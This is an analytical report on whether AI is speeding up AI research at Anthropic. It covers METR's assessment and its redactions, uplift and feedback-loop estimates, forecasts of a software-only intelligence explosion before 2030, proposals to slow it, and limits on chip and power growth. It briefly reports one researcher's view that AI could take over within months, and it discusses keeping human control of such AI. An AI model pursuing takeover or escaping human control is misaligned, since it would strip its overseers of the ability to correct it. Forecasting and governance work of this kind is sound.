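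The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A statistical method estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later line's slope by the earlier line's.

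METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The real uncertainty is wider. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, because a test shows which tasks a model can do but not how much harder one task is than another. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

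When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Results from unreleased models made a lasting change in Anthropic's trend look more likely. The earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year, and the company placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the earlier trend, so someone who saw only the released models could conclude that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that conclusion hard to defend.

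Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. The true figure could be lower, partly because Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 makes the later increase look larger.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has exactly doubled, an 80% share means it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

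The attribution to AI is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more. Running more experiments also takes more compute, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out growth in experiment compute as a cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli has argued that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

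METR also reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff saw early signs of such contributions. The speed-up so far therefore comes mainly from people working with AI.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

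Readers can therefore check part of the benchmark analysis, but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. They also can't check its view that no obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) considers a significant finding in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders now have to estimate *r* from papers and staff numbers, and the missing figures on algorithmic progress would have helped. Publishing everything might still not have settled these questions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

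METR accepts donations but no payment for its assessments. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies do give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

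An earlier disagreement shows how much public wording can matter. Anthropic's published risk report for August said that AI had sped up the company's research less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

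### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speedup at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software had to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. If software and compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four means tripling software's contribution. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, its contribution has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra therefore estimates a 2.5- to 3-fold rise, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain and AI may not have caused the whole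 speed-up.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that extra labour can speed up progress without limit (ρ = 0). Under these assumptions, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a pace 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step depends on ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more help from AI. Because Anthropic has been moving faster for some months, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 and says it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

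Cotra compares an uplift of ten to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. That is a larger gain than replacing each researcher with a team of ten, because a team duplicates work and needs coordinating.

The assumption about experiment compute matters most. If compute has two thirds of the weight, the required increase in labour is the cube of the software speed-up, or between 8 and 27 times. If labour and compute are strong complements, even unlimited labour might not be enough. With a ρ of −1, extra labour can at most double the old pace, so AI labour could not have produced the 2.5-fold increase in Cotra's first step. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the tightest compute bottlenecks, unless experiment compute also grew faster than before.

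Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure. In informal Slack polls in October, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress can keep speeding up on its own only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 15%. They put the actual gain at 9% at most, based on a fourfold uplift. The calculation that follows repeats this comparison with the newer figures. It is this report's own, not METR's or Cotra's.

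At 1.9 times the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's scores rose about 26 points in the year to October 2026. The eight months before that, back to the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, add about 9 points at the old rate. If there was no uplift at the start and a tenfold uplift at the end, the gain per point is

ln 10 ÷ 35 = 2.30 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%, less than half the threshold. The result is higher if the whole uplift arrived in the last year:

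| Uplift by October 2026 | Gain per point since February 2025 (35 points) | Gain per point since October 2025 (26 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4% | 5% |
| 10 times | 7% | 9% |
| 12 times | 7% | 10% |
| 50 times | 11% | 15% |
| 190 times | 15% | 20% |

Even these percentages overstate the gain in total research effort, because the uplift applies only to people's work and research also uses compute. With Cotra's equal weights for the two, a tenfold uplift raises total effort only 3.2-fold, which halves the gain to about 3% or 4% per point. Staff may also overstate the uplift they report if they think mainly of the tasks where AI helps most.

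The comparison treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on Epoch AI's, although scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. Cotra's estimate comes from the doubling, so it isn't independent evidence for it. If Epoch AI's higher estimate of efficiency growth is right, the threshold could be as low as 9%. The most favourable figures would then just reach it, but only because they leave out the role of compute. The latest points may also have raised research effort more than the average point did.

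On these numbers, AI has made research at Anthropic much faster, but the feedback is not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on fixed compute. Both can be true because the speedup measures how much AI helps now, while continued acceleration depends on how much each further improvement adds to that help.

### Surveys, code and supervision

Researchers' reports of their own speed have been unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In METR's experience with its own surveys, people have difficulty answering complicated quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026).

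Controlled trials avoid this problem but have become hard to run. METR's trial in early 2025 found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. By early 2026, according to METR (2026), developers were probably benefiting more from AI, but a follow-up trial could not show how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure task times when developers ran several AI agents at once.

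Records of code don't depend on anyone's memory. METR's Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output, measured against 2021 to 2024, implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone. For example, if coding accounts for half of a researcher's useful output, and code and other work combine in the same way as labour and compute in Cotra's model, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa finds that the conclusion holds under several standard models. However, it requires each line of code to be as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the argument.

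Anthropic also reported that Claude had written over 80% of its merged code by May 2026. This share shows how widely staff use AI, but it is weak evidence of how much faster they work. If a researcher could write some code in an hour, but instead spends 50 minutes explaining the task to AI and checking the result, all of that code counts as written by AI, although the researcher saves only ten minutes.

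The share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision is a more direct measure of automation. Anthropic put this share at 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. If that work used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, while the rest is no faster, research speeds up by at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. AI also speeds up the other 74%, so the total speed-up could be much higher. The rise within five months is more striking, since acceleration before full automation depends on how quickly the human share shrinks.

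The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to treating Anthropic's data as evidence of an intelligence explosion. He argues that delegating a task is different from automating a whole process, and that neither necessarily speeds up progress. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies. These companies ship products moderately faster, but Narayanan finds it unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the work between tasks, which is essential and hard to describe. In Anthropic's data, 0% of work was yet at the highest level of automation.

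The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models is a measure of inputs. The share could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.5% to 50%. Compute that runs coding models can't also run experiments, so OpenAI must expect the extra AI labour to be worth more than the experiments it gives up.

None of these figures measures discoveries, but METR's study of public records, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, did. It found no clear acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling at Anthropic. Secrecy could explain the difference. The index of capabilities also rises when developers improve training data and post-training, which most of the public records don't capture.

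### What well-specified tasks leave out

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that METR's results don't show that AI is close to improving itself. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that a program can check, and developers use reinforcement learning to train models on this kind of task. Faster progress on benchmarks may therefore mean that developers have become better at this training, while the abilities that research requires improve more slowly.

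METR's caveats support part of this. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. But the feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, and Salvaggio accepts that AI has made real gains on tasks a program can check, such as coding. It is unclear how much of AI research resembles these tasks.

Salvaggio's best evidence is a study from the summer of 2026 that gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents had to design and run their own experiments without seeing the papers, and the researchers graded the results. The agents handled much of the engineering but failed badly at the research. They used feedback poorly and did not start again when an approach was clearly failing.

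This is a serious problem for claims that AI can soon run the whole process, and it agrees with METR's finding that AI makes no highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. It is much weaker evidence against the doubling, because people at Anthropic can choose the questions and abandon bad approaches while AI does the work in between. Newer models may also overcome some of these failures, as Narayanan acknowledges about similar limitations in his own research on agents.

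Salvaggio adds that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, so a loop without new sources of variety may repeat itself instead of improving. Anthropic's measurements can't test this objection, because its human researchers still provide much of that variety.

Anthropic's commercial interests are one reason to question the assessment. When it appeared, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and evidence of rapid progress could attract investors. Anthropic also controlled which evidence readers could see. However, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and in August Anthropic had publicly given a lower figure than METR thought its data supported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions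 made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

None of this establishes that the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion. METR says that outsiders must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### One speed-up or a loop that sustains itself

A year of faster progress could come from a one-time gain. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops becoming more useful to them. Scores rise quickly at first, but researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, and the pace falls back towards what new chips and staff can support. If AI's help keeps growing just fast enough to offset the harder problems, scores follow a steeper straight line. Scores keep accelerating without faster growth in other inputs only if better AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset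 the harder problems.

At its recent pace, Anthropic gains about 13 points every half-year. Over the next three half-years, it might gain 13, 11 and then 9 points after a one-time gain, or 13, 16 and then 20 in a self-sustaining loop.

METR's main method can't distinguish these cases because it fits one straight line to all the data after October 2025. To test whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI compares a straight line and a line with a break against several curves that keep getting steeper. Distinguishing these patterns requires more data than one year of models provides. It also requires harder tests, because Anthropic's models already do so well on many benchmarks that further gains are difficult to measure.

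Even an upward curve would not show a self-sustaining loop if compute was growing faster too. The clearest sign would be half-yearly gains that keep rising while training compute, experiment compute and research staff grow no faster than before. Evidence for a software-only explosion would have to be stronger, with gains rising while the supply of chips stayed flat, or at least rising by more than the added chips could explain. To look for either pattern, outsiders would need each model's score from the day staff could first use it, and the amount of compute and staff used to develop it.

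## How likely is it before 2030?

For a software-only intelligence explosion to happen before 2030, AI first has to become able to do nearly all AI research, with enough time left for the explosion itself. Progress then has to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, quickly enough to fit years of progress into months. Companies and governments also have to let it happen. Most published forecasts cover only one or two of these conditions, so a high probability for the first is only weak evidence that an explosion is likely.

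### Multiplying the four probabilities

The chance that all four conditions hold is the product of their probabilities, provided that each one assumes the earlier conditions hold. The values in this example are illustrative and do not come from any forecaster. Suppose the first three conditions each have a 50% chance and the last has an 80% chance:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10

The result is 10%. The table shows how it moves when one value changes and the others stay the same.

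| Condition | Example value | Result with a lower value | Result with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028 | 50% | 5% (if 25%) | 17% (if 85%) |
| Progress then keeps accelerating on fixed chips | 50% | 5% (if 25%) | 15% (if 75%) |
| Three years of progress take six months or less, before 2030 | 50% | 4% (if 20%) | 16% (if 80%) |
| Nobody slows it down enough to prevent this | 80% | 5% (if 40%) | 12% (if 95%) |

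The result is 0.5% with all four lower values and 48% with all four higher values. Moderate disagreements about each condition can therefore produce a nearly hundredfold disagreement about the result.

Some earlier estimates relate to these conditions. Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion 49% of the time, which is relevant to the second condition. Davidson and Houlden gave a 60% chance of fitting three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance of fitting in ten. Their estimates combine the second and third conditions but have no deadline, and they assume that the first and last conditions hold.

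The conditions also affect one another. In an example from Chan and colleagues, progress takes 17 months to become ten times as fast. If AI took over the research at the end of 2028, progress would not reach that speed before 2030 unless the takeover itself brought a large jump. If AI took over at the end of 2027, progress would reach that speed seven months before 2030. Someone who expects earlier automation should therefore raise the third probability as well as the first. The multiplication also leaves out the possibility of a jump so large that no further acceleration is needed, so the result is slightly too low.

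### What the forecasts predict

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions (METR, 2025). They asked for the probability that "before 2029, there is a two-year period" in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

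That is a different event from a software-only explosion. Growth from additional chips counts towards it, although both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely. It requires progress to be only three times as fast, compared with six times to fit three years of progress into six months. But it requires six years' worth of growth rather than three, and the deadline is a year earlier.

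When the two groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, their median estimates moved closer together, to 20.5% and 18%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that capable. METR considers the results only suggestive, because few people took part and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark addressed the first condition in May 2026, when he put the chance at "60%+" that by the end of 2028 an AI system "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor" (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He also gave a 30% chance for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

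Clark relies mainly on benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model, Claude models improved from a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI did worse than human teams at fine-tuning other models, scoring 25% to 28% compared with the teams' 51%.

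Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, despite some early signs of creativity in mathematics and computer science, but argues that it may not need to. Most progress in AI has come from enlarging a system, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and ideas like the transformer are rare. Clark accepts that AI without this creativity would improve itself more slowly. AI could therefore build its own successors but take as long to build each one as the last, in which case the first condition would hold and the second would fail.

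Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's time horizon and tentatively conclude that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They assume the horizon doubles about every three months, but a slower rate also gives roughly that date. Clark puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, would take 6.4 more doublings. With the 131-day doubling time Tadepalli uses, that would happen around June 2028. A model at that point would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research.

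The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that builds models of AI progress. In August 2026 its main milestone was the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Halstead put the chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 at 60%, compared with 70% in the group's model. The AI Futures Project explained that the lower figure allows for unknown errors.

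In November the group forecast a harder milestone at an earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

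The two estimates that most closely match a software-only explosion come from the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described a scenario in which a fixed pool of compute produces something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years and put the estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project at over 50%.

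| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Chance | Chips fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years | Before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | No |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor | End of 2028 | Over 60% | Not stated |
| Halstead, for the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | 60% | No |
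| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI completes projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | None given | No |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | "Likely" | No |
| Erdil, quoted by Patel, November 2026 | Software-only explosion | November 2029 | 10–20% | Yes |
| Kokotajlo, as Erdil puts it in Patel, November 2026 | Software-only explosion | November 2029 | Over 50% | Yes |

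Only the last three rows reflect METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The first three forecasts are older, and Chan and colleagues extrapolate from data METR published in January 2026.

### The case for 2027

One of the AI Futures Project's August methods shows why METR's finding moved forecasts so much. It subtracts 1 from the uplift AI gives programmers (an uplift of 1 means no help) and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. With these estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

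Cotra estimates from METR's findings that researchers at Anthropic already had a tenfold uplift in October. From there, the remainder has to grow only from 9 to 19, just over one doubling, which moves the date to spring 2027. The comparison is rough, because Cotra's figure covers research work in general and could easily be too high.

Lifland and colleagues used several other methods. One assumes that AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, which gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another uses Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does and gives late 2027. A third uses how much more productive Anthropic's staff say AI makes them and gives mid-2028. The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence, because the methods rely heavily on about a year of data from one company.

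The group's earliest date, a median of February 2027, comes from its full model. If progress is twice as fast as before and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, so Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched it and looked at what happened next. But a result this unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. They looked for an error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later.

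New evidence from METR is a simpler reason to take short timelines more seriously than in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the unusually strong results of Claude Mythos Preview were probably a fluke or the product of one very large increase in training compute. But newer internal models kept to the faster trend, which counts against a fluke, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause that trend. Todd had expected an intelligence explosion in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two if progress accelerated.

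Others have changed their views more. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants a pause. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

An explosion requires more than early automation. Kokotajlo thinks that full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027 and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. He thinks AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly. The combined probability exceeds 50% only if every condition has a high probability. For example, 85% for automation and 80% each for acceleration and compression give 54%, before allowing for a slowdown.

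Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder has also moved a lot, from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *AI 2027* (2025), the group's best-known scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues used the year they thought most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. In August the group judged that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later.

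### The case against

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a detailed sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion soon.

Keeping up the pace of AI improvement has taken exponentially more resources, and ideas keep getting harder to find. Better AI may therefore be needed just to maintain the pace, so a company's researchers could become far more productive every year without its models improving any faster. Naam adds that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive figures for AI's performance lead to much smaller gains in practice.

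METR's finding came six weeks later and weakens this case's claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. It affects the estimate of the loop's strength much less. Even with a tenfold uplift at Anthropic, the loop is four or five times too weak to meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, or two to three times too weak using Epoch AI's higher figure for efficiency growth.

The best reply to Naam is that these figures describe a loop in which people still do much of the work. If people are the bottleneck, each task that AI takes over helps more than the last. A loop that is five times too weak in 2026 could therefore become strong enough without any change in how hard ideas are to find. But Naam doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway progress. Whether it would depends on whether *r* is above 1 with a fixed stock of chips, which existing estimates can't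 settle. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

An explosion requires the loop to continue through many tenfold improvements before it runs out, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to call that likely. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo replies that automation looks close enough for the question to be tested soon. Both agree that even Erdil's probability, 10% to 20% within three years, is high enough for society to need a plan.

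Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, became less comfortable with what people concluded from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, not towards AI that matches top experts at everything. Matching experts at everything may require data from fields where nobody can collect them quickly. This is a strong objection to the 35% to 65% forecast, but it matters less for a software-only explosion, which could begin with AI that is superhuman only at AI research. A shortage of such data could still make the explosion narrow or short.

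Tadepalli also thinks growth in experiment compute is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, part of the speed-up would disappear with a fixed stock of chips, and extending the recent trend would predict a software-only explosion too early.

### Could companies or governments slow it down?

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

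Such a limit would work better against a software-only explosion than a cap on chips, which better algorithms can get around. But it needs a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could keep making models more capable while their perplexity stayed within the limit.

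The proposal is not yet binding. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures companies have to report. Better reporting could reveal an intelligence explosion early, but would not slow it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period, and ways to pause particular research in data centres.

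International agreement is also at an early stage. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI and disclosure of risks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

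Competition makes a voluntary slowdown difficult, because a company that stops alone may fall behind. Companies would need a way to check that their rivals had stopped too, but research on AI software is easier to hide than a new data centre. Investors are also funding efforts to speed up AI research. Clark notes that one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $500 million to automate it.

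A temporary slowdown could still prevent an explosion before 2030. If AI took over the research at the end of 2028, a one-year pause would use up all the remaining time. If AI took over early in 2027, the same pause would leave almost two years. Governments and companies would also have had only a few months to agree on it.

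## How fast can chips, data centres and power grow by 2030?

If better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion, AI will improve only about as fast as companies can add hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Keeping up that rate until the end of 2030 would take roughly two thirds as much electricity as the world now generates, and more than half of the world's income. Growth in computing capacity will therefore slow before then, unless AI makes the whole economy grow far faster than it does today.

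### From a chip design to a working data centre

Epoch AI measures AI compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. It draws 700 watts and costs about $25,000.

Engineers take years to design a new chip, but once the design is finished, Nvidia can order as many copies as the factories can make. The factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a step called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes, several dozen a year. Each wafer then goes through hundreds of further steps over about three months. One wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100.

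The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked so that data can reach the processor quickly. An H100 uses five of these stacks. In a step called advanced packaging, manufacturers mount the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. The finished chips go into racks in a data centre. Less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), and cooling takes a large share of the rest. A data centre therefore draws more than 1.4 kilowatts to run a 700-watt chip.

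| Stage | Approximate time to add capacity |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Years for a new chip, none for more copies of an existing one |
| Lithography machines | More than a year |
| Chip factory | Two to four years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two years or more for a new factory, less to convert an existing one |
| Advanced packaging | One to two years |
| Data centre | Under two years |
| Large electrical transformer | More than a year |
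| Gas turbines on site | About four months in the fastest cases |

The first five rows give typical industry figures. The data-centre figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which covers the largest sites. The figure for transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming power, is from scenarica's *The Crossover* (2026). The last row is based on a site where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 140 megawatts running in 122 days.

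Manufacturers publish little about their output of AI memory or packaging, so sales of finished chips are the best measure of the whole supply chain's output. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled in a year, so about 13 million of them were sold in 2025.

### What limits growth in 2026?

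AI uses only a few percent of US electricity, so its consumption can grow much faster than the total supply. This makes it misleading to compare growth in energy capacity (15% a year) with growth in chip production (45% a year), as a Stanford course page does to conclude that energy is the current bottleneck.

*3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel's views, identifies memory and processors as the bottlenecks instead. Patel thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts (GW) of power a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, but he expects an "enormous incoming memory crunch".

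The construction times support Patel's view. A company short of power can install gas turbines within months if they are available, while a company short of memory has to wait for a factory that someone should have started building in 2023 or 2024. However, turbines are not always available quickly. According to the same summary, money spent in 2025 pays for turbines and power contracts in 2027 to 2029.

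Individual projects often wait for power. Ostrovsky reports that grid connections have been a bottleneck for AI companies, which is why many now generate electricity on site. Late construction also delays projects. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter of 2026, partly because other companies delivered capacity late.

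The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so there was a shortage somewhere in the supply chain. Memory and advanced chipmaking probably limit the total world supply of AI chips, while power more often limits a particular site. The public evidence for this is thin.

### Three paths to the end of 2030

Growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at this pace, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

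The projection below is a calculation from published figures, not a forecast by any of the sources. It makes four assumptions:

1. The starting point is 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.
2. They need 22 GW. OpenAI had 1.9 GW for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The total is consistent with a January 2026 estimate, reported by The Decoder, that the chips alone need over 10 GW.
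3. Each year, a watt and a dollar both buy 30% more compute. Epoch AI gives this rate for cost, and OpenAI's growth in compute and power implies a similar one for energy.
4. A gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion, including the chips. The Information attributes this figure to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an upper estimate. It stays constant because compute per watt and compute per dollar improve at the same rate.

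If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, it rises 391-fold in five years. Energy efficiency improves 3.7-fold over the same period, so power has to rise about 105-fold, from 22 GW to about 2,300 GW. The same calculation applies to 2.5-fold annual growth.

The third path starts from spending. Analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend $777 billion in 2026 and then $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The calculation counts all of this as AI spending and omits other buyers, two errors that partly offset each other.

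| | 3.3-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | Spending levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, end of 2030 | 7.8 billion | 2.0 billion | 260 million |
| Power needed, end of 2030 | 2,300 GW | 580 GW | 130 GW |
| Power added during 2030 | 1,400 GW | 280 GW | 24 GW |
| Spending during 2030 | $70 trillion | $14 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

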